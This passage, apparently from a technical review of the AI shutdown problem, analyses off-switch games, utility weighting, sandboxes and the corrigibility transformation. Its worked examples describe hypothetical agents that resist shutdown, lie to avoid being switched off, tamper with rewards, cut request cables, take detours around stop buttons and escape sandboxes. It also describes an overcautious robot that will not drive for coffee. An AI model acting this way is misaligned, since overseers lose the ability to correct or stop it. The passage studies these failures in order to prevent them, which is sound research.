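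Attainable utility preservation does better in some environments because its penalty depends on the environment. The penalty compares what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could have achieved by doing nothing. In one small grid world, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it steps on a tile that disables the off switch. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly changes what it can achieve and brings a large penalty. This works only in the fairly narrow set of cases where inaction leads straight to shutdown, and Turner does not offer it as a solution. For further work, Turner suggests writing down which policies would be acceptable in each environment and seeing what reasoning produces them, which is close to starting from a constraint.

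### From permutations to behaviour

Like Krakovna and Kramar's count, these fractions predict behaviour only if training is equally likely to produce every permutation of the rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the problem with examples aimed at Turner and colleagues' earlier theorem that most permutations favour states that keep more options open.

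An agent that values being off at 3 and no other state at more than 2 will shut down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares it to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make the person a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one.

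Thorstad's other example, Dreamland, replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, though it can count sheep there in various ways. If the network is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. In Turner's environment, suppose a corrected agent could finish in any of 20 harmless rooms, while an uncorrected one still has three places to go. If all 23 rewards differ, allowing correction is best for 20/23 of the permutations, or about 87%, although the way the agent learns hasn't changed.

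Anyone who accepts that conclusion has an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. One could reply that a clever agent would see all the rooms as much the same, but then the number of states is no longer a guide to what agents want. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, and it does seem the more natural response. Turner has also since warned that the correction analysis treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, when rewards in training mostly shape how a system behaves.

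These objections make the fractions a poor estimate of how often real systems would resist. They don't affect the argument about constant rewards, because it doesn't rely on counting. That argument shows that no single objective over the three places can both give an agent a preference about where it ends up and make it accept every correction. Thornley's theorems, which concern an agent's preferences in general, don't rely on counting either.

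### Making shutdown the goal

In the example with rewards of 10, 9 and 8, the agent wanted people to correct it and would trick them into doing so. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, asks whether a designer could use such a preference as a safety device. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and it pursues its secondary goal, doing the work people want from it, only if it fails at the first. This is similar to Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI, but Conitzer adds a plan for making the AI's easiest way of shutting down harmless.

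The plan uses two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak, with a simple, fast and reliable off button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. An AI that can get out of the inner sandbox switches itself off, while one that is too weak to get out works on its secondary goal. Any capability that would worry the designers should also let the AI leave the inner sandbox quickly. If they worry about unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public website, tell the AI about it, and shut the AI down after a single visit. If they worry about manipulation, they can set puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person.

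Conitzer sketches a proof that such a scheme could prevent dangerous AI, describing each system by a list of its capability levels. For every dangerous list c, suppose that there is a lower list a such that:

1. a, or any list above it, is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will at some point test an AI whose list b lies between a and c, and finish the test before trying anything stronger.
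3. That AI will break out at once and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

Under these assumptions, nobody builds an AI with list c, because an AI with list b is built first and its shutdown ends development. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the proof mainly to show how much has to go right. The designers have to anticipate every dangerous capability, and capabilities must not jump from below a to c in one step.

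The fourth assumption looks especially doubtful. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI resumes work, and each repair reduces the safety margin. Conitzer also imagines an AI that escapes the inner sandbox after society has relied on it for years. The puzzles should therefore be ones that an AI solves either immediately or never.

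An error in the secondary goal does little harm if the AI can reach the button, because it never pursues that goal. An error in the primary goal can be more harmful. An AI whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it and keep running, then gather resources to make sure that the press registered. An AI whose only goal is to be off might achieve that by destroying a great deal else. Conitzer suggests the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. Even with this goal, a system previously trained to complete every objective might postpone the shutdown until it has finished the secondary task, making large changes in the world along the way. The scheme deliberately drops the condition against an AI pressing its own button, so its safety depends on the AI not preferring a more harmful way to shut down.

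### An agent that has something to learn from a stop instruction

All the agents so far treat their objective as settled. Clark argues that such an agent has a reason to weaken people's power to stop it even if its objective is good. Suppose the objective is the total welfare of ten million people, ten of whom can stop the system. Taking control away from those ten could reduce the total by at most a millionth, if everyone starts equally well off and nobody else is harmed. The agent gains from doing this if avoiding interruption would raise the expected total by more than that. The argument assumes that the objective just adds up welfare and that the agent expects to learn nothing from an instruction to stop.

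The second assumption may be false, because people usually have a reason for telling a machine to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad points out that a request to shut down should raise an agent's estimate of the chance that continuing would be disastrous. An agent that cares about avoiding the disaster may then prefer to stop.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this idea. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's objective is to maximize value to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person approves the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Acting is worth E[U], and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] because the person blocks the action whenever U is negative. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting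 or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if U could be either positive or negative.

The first numerical example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) comes from Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance Alice approves, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

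If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still asks, but it gains only half a point. When the action looks good on average, the gain from asking equals the expected loss that the person would prevent, which is 0.4 × 20 = 8 in the first case and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the second. If answering a question takes attention that Alice values at one point, the assistant in the second case books without asking.

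In the model, the agent's ordinary objective gives it an incentive to obey shutdown commands, without a constraint or a special reward for shutting down. But this incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that its plan is good, even when that confidence is mistaken.

### When the answer may mislead

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics. Neth raises the possibility of another source of error, a noisy channel that occasionally turns Alice's yes into a no or her no into a yes.

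Suppose the channel reverses one answer in fifty, and the assistant follows the answer it receives. With the range of −10 to 90, correct answers contribute 0.98 × 40.5 = 39.69. When answers are reversed, the assistant makes only the bad bookings, and these contribute 0.02 × (−0.5) = −0.01. The total is 39.68, less than the 40 from booking without asking. An error rate above about 1.2% removes the incentive to defer. In the less certain case, with the range of −40 to 60, the rate would have to exceed about 31% to remove it.

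The assistant loses nothing by listening to the answer, because it is free to ignore it. If it hears a no, the chance that Alice really said no is about 84%. But the bad bookings are only mildly bad and the good ones are very good, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. An assistant that maximises Alice's expected utility would therefore book the hotel even after hearing a no. Learning what people want is different from obeying them, and the two lead to the same action in the off-switch game only because the answer in that game is, by assumption, always right.

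Neth also doubts that AI agents will always want to learn. The game relies on a result like I. J. Good's theorem, which says that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which sets its new probability for a claim to its old probability for that claim given the evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. An agent that suspects it will update incorrectly may also turn it down.

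A real system should have that suspicion, because exact conditionalisation is NP-hard and large systems will have to approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which an expected utility maximiser must refuse free information. That situation may not involve an off switch, so the argument shows that the guarantee has exceptions but not how often an agent would meet them. Garbled answers seem the more practical worry, because a little noise is enough to make a confident agent stop deferring.

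### When the person cannot see everything

The basic game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational person and an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly.

In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

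| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user on version 1.0 refuses because that version's two cases average −1, and a user on version 2.0 approves because its two cases average +2. The overall average is 1. The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, even though its objective contains no mistake. Requiring it always to wait lowers the average by 3/4.

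Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user already knows everything relevant that it knows. If the assistant is the one who knows everything relevant, it never needs to defer. It would be natural to expect that telling the user more always moves the assistant towards deferring, but it can do the opposite. In a second example there are three versions and two types of code, again equally likely:

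| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. The user approves when the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise. With type A code, waiting yields a total of 3 across the three versions, while running the code immediately yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so the assistant waits. It also waits with type B code.

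If the user can see the full number, they start to approve on 1.1, because a gain of 3 outweighs a loss of 2. With type A code, waiting now yields −2 + 3 = 1, which is less than 2, so the assistant stops asking. The pair's average rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user loses the chance to refuse type A code.

Better communication can also fix the problem. In the first example, if the assistant tells the user which type of code it has, the user can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Always waiting is then the best policy. But this depends on the assistant being able to tell the user everything relevant. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

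### When the model of human values is wrong

The assistants in those games have the same objective as the people they assist. Carey asks what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the part of the system that represents human values. The games are a kind of supervision POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The person recommends an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot knows the form of the person's reward function but not the value of one parameter, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

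In the first game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot has the correct reward model with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes it believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be according to the off-switch argument, but this doesn't help. Both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so the robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is. The person's recommendations are evidence only about θ, so none of them could change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and people lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

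Carey then adds a chance to shut the robot down after it has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. If the robot still decides whether to obey, the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better and ignores the instruction, so the loss of 2.5 remains.

Suppose instead that engineers hard-code the robot to shut down whenever someone tells it to. The person can recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one is switched off for 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey's remaining games keep the hard-coded obedience but let the robot take a detour around the point where people can stop it:

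| Game | What the faulty robot does | Best average for people | Condition in *Corrigibility* that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | Below 0 | Incentive to shut down when told |
| Hard-coded obedience, no detour | Shuts down | 0.9 | None in this game |
| Hard-coded obedience, detour available | Takes the detour | Below 0 | No incentive to prevent the press; stoppable subagents |
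| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, and so does the correct robot | 0 | No incentive to press its own button |
| Compensation for shutdown, detour slightly costly | Shuts down | 0.9 | None in this game |
| Compensation for shutdown, detour slightly profitable | Takes the detour | Below 0 | No incentive to prevent the press; stoppable subagents |

The conditions on subagents and on preventing the press fail together because a robot could also avoid the button by turning itself into a robot without one. The last two games differ only in whether avoiding the button brings a trivial loss or a trivial gain. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic as a loss, since a robot might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button.

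The theorem behind the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about human values are correct given the evidence, so it does not apply to the faulty robot. Carey expects similar failures from a wrong prior or discount rate. Checks can catch some of these errors. In a proposal called policy mixing, the robot follows orders for a set number of steps and then tests whether its model predicts the person's orders accurately. But a system that corrects for some kinds of error can still resist shutdown when it has a different kind. To be corrigible in every case, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

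Every shutdown method fails if its assumptions are wrong, as a defender of the uncertainty approach can point out. A shutdown constraint fails if the agent overestimates how easily its outside processes can be stopped, and hard-coded obedience fails in Carey's own games as soon as there is a detour. But methods differ in how much has to be right. Carey wants a shutdown system to rely on something like one small, verified module instead of an entire prior and reward function.

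Shutdown is also less reliable when one fault can both create the need for it and prevent it. A single sign error does both when the robot decides for itself whether to obey. If obedience is hard-coded and there is no detour, people suffer the loss of 50 only if the obedience module also fails. If the module fails independently one time in a hundred, the expected loss from the sign error falls from 2.5 to 0.025. A detour brings it back to 2.5 even if the module works perfectly, because the faulty reward model gives the robot a reason to avoid receiving the instruction.

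## Giving shutdown priority over the task through weights

The robot with hard-coded obedience in Carey's games still took the detour because its faulty reward model scored it above being switched off. A designer could instead put the safety requirements into the utility function and weight them so heavily that no gain on the task makes up for breaking them. Nayebi builds such a function from five weighted terms and proves that, in a game with one round, every optimal policy waits for human approval. This answers the third question about existence for that game, because the same construction secures compliance for every task objective within fixed limits.

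### A ranking with no exchange rate

An agent with a lexicographic ranking compares two options on its first goal and considers its second goal only if they tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the example of an agent choosing between two routes. From one starting point, the left route is safer and the right route has a higher reward, so the agent goes left. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it goes right for the higher reward.

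The continuity axiom of ordinary expected utility theory rules out such rankings. It says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Suppose only C is unsafe, and the agent puts avoiding unsafe outcomes above everything else. Then any gamble with a chance of C is worse than B, and removing that chance leaves A, which is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Hausner proved in 1954 that expected utilities still work if continuity is dropped and the other axioms are kept, but each utility becomes a list of numbers compared in order.

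A finite weight on shutdown can sometimes imitate strict priority. An agent that ranks the four warehouse actions by shutdown probability first will idle, and so will one that puts a weight above 600 on shutdown. The weight has to exceed the largest possible gain on the task divided by the smallest gap in shutdown probability between actions. If idling still guarantees shutdown and a better link raises the probability of shutdown under maintenance to 0.9999, for the same 6-point gain, the weight must exceed 60,000.

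With randomised policies, the gaps can be arbitrarily small. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward function ranks all policies in the same order as a lexicographic rule. Weights can still work for a designer who cares only about the top choice, because a finite Markov decision process has finitely many deterministic policies and therefore a smallest gap between them. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, replace weights with a two-stage method that maximises the average reward while guaranteeing the best possible probability of staying safe.

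### The case against a single reward

Nayebi's argument for separate terms begins with an impossibility claim about agents that maximise the discounted sum of one reward. The environment has three special features:

- Switching off leads to a state with a reward of 0 forever.
- A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function gives them positive rewards.

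Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in *Corrigibility* across environments of this kind. The proof considers each feature in turn. An agent that expects a positive total reward from continuing won't switch off for a reward of 0. If genuine rewards are at most 1, tampering gives a constant reward of 3, and the discount factor is 0.9, then tampering yields a discounted total of 30 and honest work at most 10, so the agent tampers. If a large enough reward lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent passes through that state to get it.

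The environment as described has no stop button, so the first step shows only that the agent won't switch itself off when nobody has asked it to. That is how it should behave. A designer can add the button to the state and penalize the agent by 1 for every step it runs after a press. Switching off is then worth 0 and continuing is worth less, so an agent that can't tamper stops when told. This uses a single reward and keeps the assumption about the off state.

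The argument therefore depends mostly on the tampering assumption. It also requires an agent that values whatever rewards it will receive after the change. An agent that judged its plans by its present reward function would gain nothing from tampering, because that function doesn't count the new constant.

### Five terms and three weight conditions

Nayebi's game adapts the partially observable off-switch game, with the same choice between acting at once, waiting for approval and switching off. Acting at once disables the off switch, and the assistant also sends the person a message. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

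| Term | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works | α₂ = 7 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, from 0 to −1 | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | The ordinary objective, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

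The fourth term is a form of attainable utility preservation. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi compares the result of the assistant's action with a world where nothing changes. A later workshop version compares it with what would happen if the assistant did nothing and everything else carried on, so the term doesn't penalize the assistant for changes it didn't cause.

The weights must fall from first to last and meet three more conditions:

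- W1: α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- W2: α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- W3: α₄ > (2B ÷ |c_min|)α₅

Each condition comes from replacing a bad choice with a better one and assuming the worst about everything else. An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 2α₁ on deference. At worst it loses 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2Bα₅ on the task, and W1 makes the gain larger than the total loss. Replacing a lie with a true statement gains 2α₃ and loses at most α₄ + 2Bα₅, which gives W2. For W3, the assistant replaces a message that has some impact with one that has none. Here c_min has to be the non-zero impact score closest to 0, because the assistant gains least by switching from that score.

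Let B = 1 and c_min = −0.5. The example weights pass all three tests:

- W1: 10 > 6 + 2.5 + 1 = 9.5
- W2: 6 > 2.5 + 1 = 3.5
- W3: 5 > (2 ÷ 0.5) × 1 = 4

According to Nayebi's Theorem 1, every optimal policy under these conditions waits, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and has the least possible impact. Subject to those priorities, it does as well as it can on the task. As with the single penalty for a bounded objective, the proof uses only the limits on the task score, so the result holds even if the score is completely wrong, as long as it stays within those limits.

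If B rises to 100, W3 requires α₄ to exceed 400. The smallest whole-number weights that then satisfy all the conditions are 703, 403, 402, 401 and 1. The designer could also keep the first four weights and cut the last to 0.01. If the terms are exact, this doesn't reduce the assistant's effort on the task, because its remaining options tie on the first four terms and even a tiny task weight breaks the tie.

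As with the coffee robot's penalty, B has to be large enough for any score the code produces, including scores caused by bugs, so clipping the score is safer than estimating its maximum.

### Learned terms

A real system would have to learn these terms from data, and it might not find the best policy. Theorem 2 allows for both problems. The model error is the largest difference, over all possible courses of the game, between the learned total and the true one. The control error is how far the policy falls short of the best available. The theorem bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact:

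probability of failure ≤ C × (control error + 4 × model error)

The constant C depends on how comfortably the weights pass the three tests. The margins are:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 12 − 5 − 2 = 5
- Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

C is 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the failure probability is at most 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16. If both are 0.0625, the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative. Errors of that size are small relative to the total score, which can range from −29 to 17.

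The guarantee does not hold if the error is unbounded. The abstract describes terms learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error, which is much harder to establish. A deference term could be accurate in a million tests and still assign a value of 1,000 to acting at once in one rare situation. The average error would look very small, but the assistant would have a strong reason to seek out that situation.

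Errors in the task objective need not weaken the bound, because the part of the proof about failures never uses the true task score. The designer can treat the faulty score as the fifth term, provided that it stays between −B and B, and count only errors in the other four terms as model error. Errors in the deference term can still weaken the bound. If the designer also counts errors in the task objective as model error, a task score that is wrong by its full range of 2 pushes the bound to at least 3.2 × 8 = 25.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

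### More than one round

The multi-round version lets the agent create subagents, which inherit the same five terms, and adds a measure of gradual loss of control. Its results are much weaker than those for one round.

Theorem 3 requires each margin to exceed 2B_max × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. In the example, B_max is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.0085. An agent with so low a discount factor values a reward in the next round at less than 1% of the same reward now, so it barely plans ahead.

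Nayebi suggests raising the weights for moderate discount factors and clipping rewards for higher ones. But raising any weight also raises B_max. Given the required order and W1, B_max is always more than 4.5α₄, while the third margin is less than |c_min|α₄, so γ must be below |c_min| ÷ (9 + |c_min|), which is at most 0.1. Clipping may not help either, because the margins come from the same rewards.

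The proof's pessimism about later rounds has a basis, because the weights do create a problem there. Suppose an honest report would lead the manager to switch the assistant off, and one false report would reassure the manager for good. Lying loses the assistant 12 on truthfulness and at most 5 on impact. By staying on, it can keep waiting for approval and collect 10 for deference in every later round, which is worth 90 at a discount factor of 0.9. As defined, the deference term is zero when the assistant is off. The assistant therefore lies to avoid shutdown so that it can keep collecting the reward for deference.

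Tampering becomes attractive too. In the workshop version, Nayebi acknowledges that the five terms form a linear sum but says that the weight gaps avoid the impossibility result for a single reward. The gaps don't avoid it if the tampering action can replace the whole sum. The constant would have to be above 34, twice the best total for a round, so tampering would gain at least 17 in every later round, or 153 in total at the same discount factor. The assistant could lose at most 46 in the current round, including any penalty for changing its own values. The positive results hold because the one-round game leaves out tampering and later rewards, and combining five terms doesn't by itself avoid the impossibility argument.

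The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With the example weights and γ = 0.005, the bound after three rounds is about 258,000 times the total error. The guarantee for people applies only if the worst expected task utility in any safe round is at least B, the maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

Nayebi's undecidability result concerns a different problem, checking an arbitrary agent after someone has hacked it. The proof builds an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given computer program eventually stops. A checker that worked for every agent could then decide whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. The result doesn't prevent a designer from proving something about a particular agent.

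Nayebi argues that a checker can efficiently test any agent over a fixed number of steps by simulation. The stated goal is to certify that the probability of a violation is exactly 0. But the test passes an agent if the estimated probability is below 1/4, so an agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten would normally pass. A stricter cut-off would help, but no finite sample of runs can show that a violation is impossible rather than very rare.

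### What the one-round proof assumes

The assistant waits because the first term rewards waiting. The theorem does not derive deference from the task or, as the original off-switch game does, from uncertainty about what people want, so the assistant defers even when it is confident. This is a reasonable design choice, but the term rewards only waiting, not shutting down afterwards. The rules of the game make the assistant stop when the person says no, so the theorem assumes obedience at the point where a real system might fail.

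Waiting itself never disables the switch, as the proof states, but a person might approve an action that damages it. The three conditions set no lower limit on α₂ apart from its place in the order. With the example weights, making the switch 10 percentage points less reliable lowers the weighted sum by 0.7, while the task can add up to 2. An assistant might therefore propose such an action if the fourth term didn't penalise it.

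Truthfulness also leaves room for manipulation. Among true messages with the least impact, the assistant sends the one that leads to the highest task score. If the faulty objective overrates delegation in the warehouse, the assistant has a reason to say "Delegating will clear the backlog" and leave out "Delegating sent out the wrong goods last week", even if both are true. Nayebi replies that the impact term blocks statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. The assistant can still raise its task score by misleading someone into a reversible mistake.

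Compliance in this game does not guarantee that people benefit. Nayebi proves this with an example in which the person always says yes, the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. The fully corrigible assistant asks, gets permission and leaves the person with −2. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. Someone therefore still has to know something about the human's true utility, even though the assistant can wait without knowing it.

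The first version of the paper calls the framework "implementable" and suggests measurements for current language models. For example, deference could be measured by the probability of a token that ends the output, and truthfulness by factual accuracy tests. The workshop version, however, says that the results are not a turn-key solution for these models.

### Utilities that differ by an infinite factor

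A finite weight on shutdown fails if the task score has no limit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that obeying a shutdown instruction should therefore count infinitely more than the task. With ordinary numbers, enough copies of a small gain exceed any large one. This is called the Archimedean property, and "non-Archimedean" utilities lack it.

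In this model, a robot is told to stop or continue, then chooses whether to shut down and what to do about the task. Its preferences about shutdown must be independent of its preferences about the task. Its utility is then the sum of a shutdown part and a task part, and it follows both instructions in every task only if the shutdown part depends on the instruction. A robot that always prefers being off will shut down when told to continue, and one that always prefers being on will block shutdown when told to stop.

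One way to give shutdown priority is to add a finite bonus for following the shutdown instruction, which must be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If a task can gain the robot at most 10 points, a bonus of 11 is enough. With three such tasks, disobeying could gain it 30 points, so the bonus has to exceed 30, and it must keep growing with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the robot no longer prefers earning 5 points on a task to earning 3.

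Their solution is to score obedience and the task separately, and to compare obedience first. A robot that follows the instruction and scores 5 on its task gets (1, 5). This beats (1, 3), and both beat (0, 1,000,000,000). The robot can still tell good work from bad, but no number of tasks, and no bug in their scores, can make disobedience worthwhile. This existence result is stronger than Nayebi's because the same construction works for every objective, bounded or not.

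If the total task score has a known limit, a large enough finite bonus gives the same choices as an infinite factor. Discounting limits the total even when the tasks never end. For example, tasks worth at most 10 each, with a discount factor of 0.9, total at most 100. The case for an infinite factor is strongest when nobody can bound the total or when the designer doesn't trust the bound.

Benavoli and colleagues also warn against learning the shutdown part from examples of people's preferences. If the examples don't record which instruction the person gave, the robot learns whatever the majority wanted and may then always shut down or never do so. They recommend building in the shutdown part and learning only the task part, but leave open how to implement such a utility.

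The model has a gap similar to the one in obedience without vigilance. Following either instruction scores 1 in the top layer, so that layer gives the robot no preference about which instruction it receives. In the model, the task's value also doesn't depend on shutdown, but a real coffee robot delivers nothing once it is off. If such a robot could influence which instruction it received, the second layer would give it a reason to talk people out of stopping it.

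### When tiny risks override the task

Strict priority can stop an agent from doing anything. Shakerinava and colleagues state the principle as an axiom called "Safety First", under which any safe option is better than any option with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small that chance and however good that option is otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose top rule is "do not kill". The robot refuses to take the car to fetch a coffee because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident.

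They reply that shutdown is an easier case. The instruction "shut down when told" is fairly clear, and people can prepare for the consequences. An aircraft's autopilot can safely switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. With similar arrangements elsewhere, the shutdown rule could take top priority without conflicting with much else.

The reply works if the rule covers only the agent's own decision to obey, which it can make with certainty. If the top rule instead covers the probability that shutdown succeeds, tiny risks matter again, and the warehouse agent idles forever, as it does under any threshold above 0.99. The agent would hardly ever consider its task, because exact ties are rare when probabilities can take any value.

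Nayebi's impact term has the same difficulty, since almost everything an assistant does changes something slightly. If the smallest impact is 0.001 instead of 0.5, W3 requires α₄ to exceed 2,000. The workshop version has two fixes. The first rounds impacts up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, α₄ needs to exceed only 20, but an impact of 0.001 is penalized as much as one of 0.1. The second ignores impacts below a chosen level, so ordinary work isn't penalized.

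A designer can apply the second idea to shutdown by treating all sufficiently reliable actions as tied. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm by Wray and colleagues that allows this kind of slack for each goal. If the warehouse agent may fall up to 0.05 short of the best shutdown probability, idling and maintaining the link are tied, so the agent maintains the link to earn 6 points. Because idling gives a shutdown probability of 1.00, the result is the same as under Åslund and Carey's constraint with a threshold of 0.95. If idling became less reliable, the slack would act like the earlier fallback rule of staying close to the best available action.

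## Rewriting an objective so that refusing shutdown gains nothing

Nayebi's weights make shutdown count for more than anything the agent can gain from the task. A designer can instead rewrite the task objective so that the agent gains nothing extra by refusing to shut down. Hudson presented a method for doing this, the corrigibility transformation, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The same method works for almost every objective, including badly wrong ones. But it doesn't guarantee any particular probability that the agent will shut down when told to.

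### The four steps

Suppose the warehouse agent is about to start a shift worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that the manager will ask it to stop before it has done anything useful. If it goes straight to work, it gets 10 points by refusing any request, or 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average by accepting. It could also first cut the cable that carries the request, which takes time and lowers the value of the shift to 9. No request can then reach it, so it gets 9 whether or not it would have accepted one.

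| Plan | Original value | Transformed value |
|---|---|---|
| Work directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Work directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Cut the cable first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Cut the cable first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse shutdown without losing any points. If engineers have forced the agent to accept, it has only two plans left, leaving the cable intact for 5 points or cutting it for 9, so it cuts the cable. Carey's robot with hard-coded obedience took its detour for the same reason. Once the agent can refuse without penalty, cutting the cable only loses it a point, so it resists only by refusing, which is a single yes-or-no choice.

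Next, the designer values each plan as if the agent were going to refuse shutdown. Both versions of working directly are then worth 10, and both versions of cutting the cable are worth 9. The agent still prefers to work directly, but it no longer cares whether it accepts or refuses.

The designer then gives the agent this predicted value immediately, as the reward for its choice, and sets its discount factor to 0. Such an agent is called myopic because it optimizes only for its next reward. It can still carry out long jobs, since the prediction looks ahead using the original discount factor. If the agent's own discount factor stayed above 0, an agent that expected a reward of 10 for every decision would have a reason to stay on and make more decisions. In Nayebi's game with many rounds, the assistant had a similar reason to lie, so that it could keep collecting its reward for deference.

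Finally, the designer adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting shutdown. The agent now works directly and accepts. It earns the bonus for deciding to accept, even if no request ever comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

In a slightly simplified version of Hudson's notation, the transformed reward for taking action a in state s is

R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δ × [1 if the agent accepts, 0 if it refuses]

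where δ is the bonus. Q_G is the expected discounted total under the original goal G if the agent takes action a, refuses any request, and from then on does whatever is best for G.

The bonus can be any positive number, whatever the objective, because the second step has already made accepting and refusing shutdown worth the same. If a bug multiplies every score by 1,000, working directly is worth 10,000 if the agent refuses and 10,000.1 if it accepts, so it still accepts. Without that step, a penalty for refusing would have to exceed 5 in the original case and 5,000 with the bug.

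An update might also improve the agent's abilities, so even the original goal could favour accepting it. Hudson's variant for such cases uses the higher of the values of accepting and refusing it, which seems to bring back an incentive to cause updates. If an upgrade would raise the value of the shift from 10 to 12, the agent would gain by getting the manager to send it.

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

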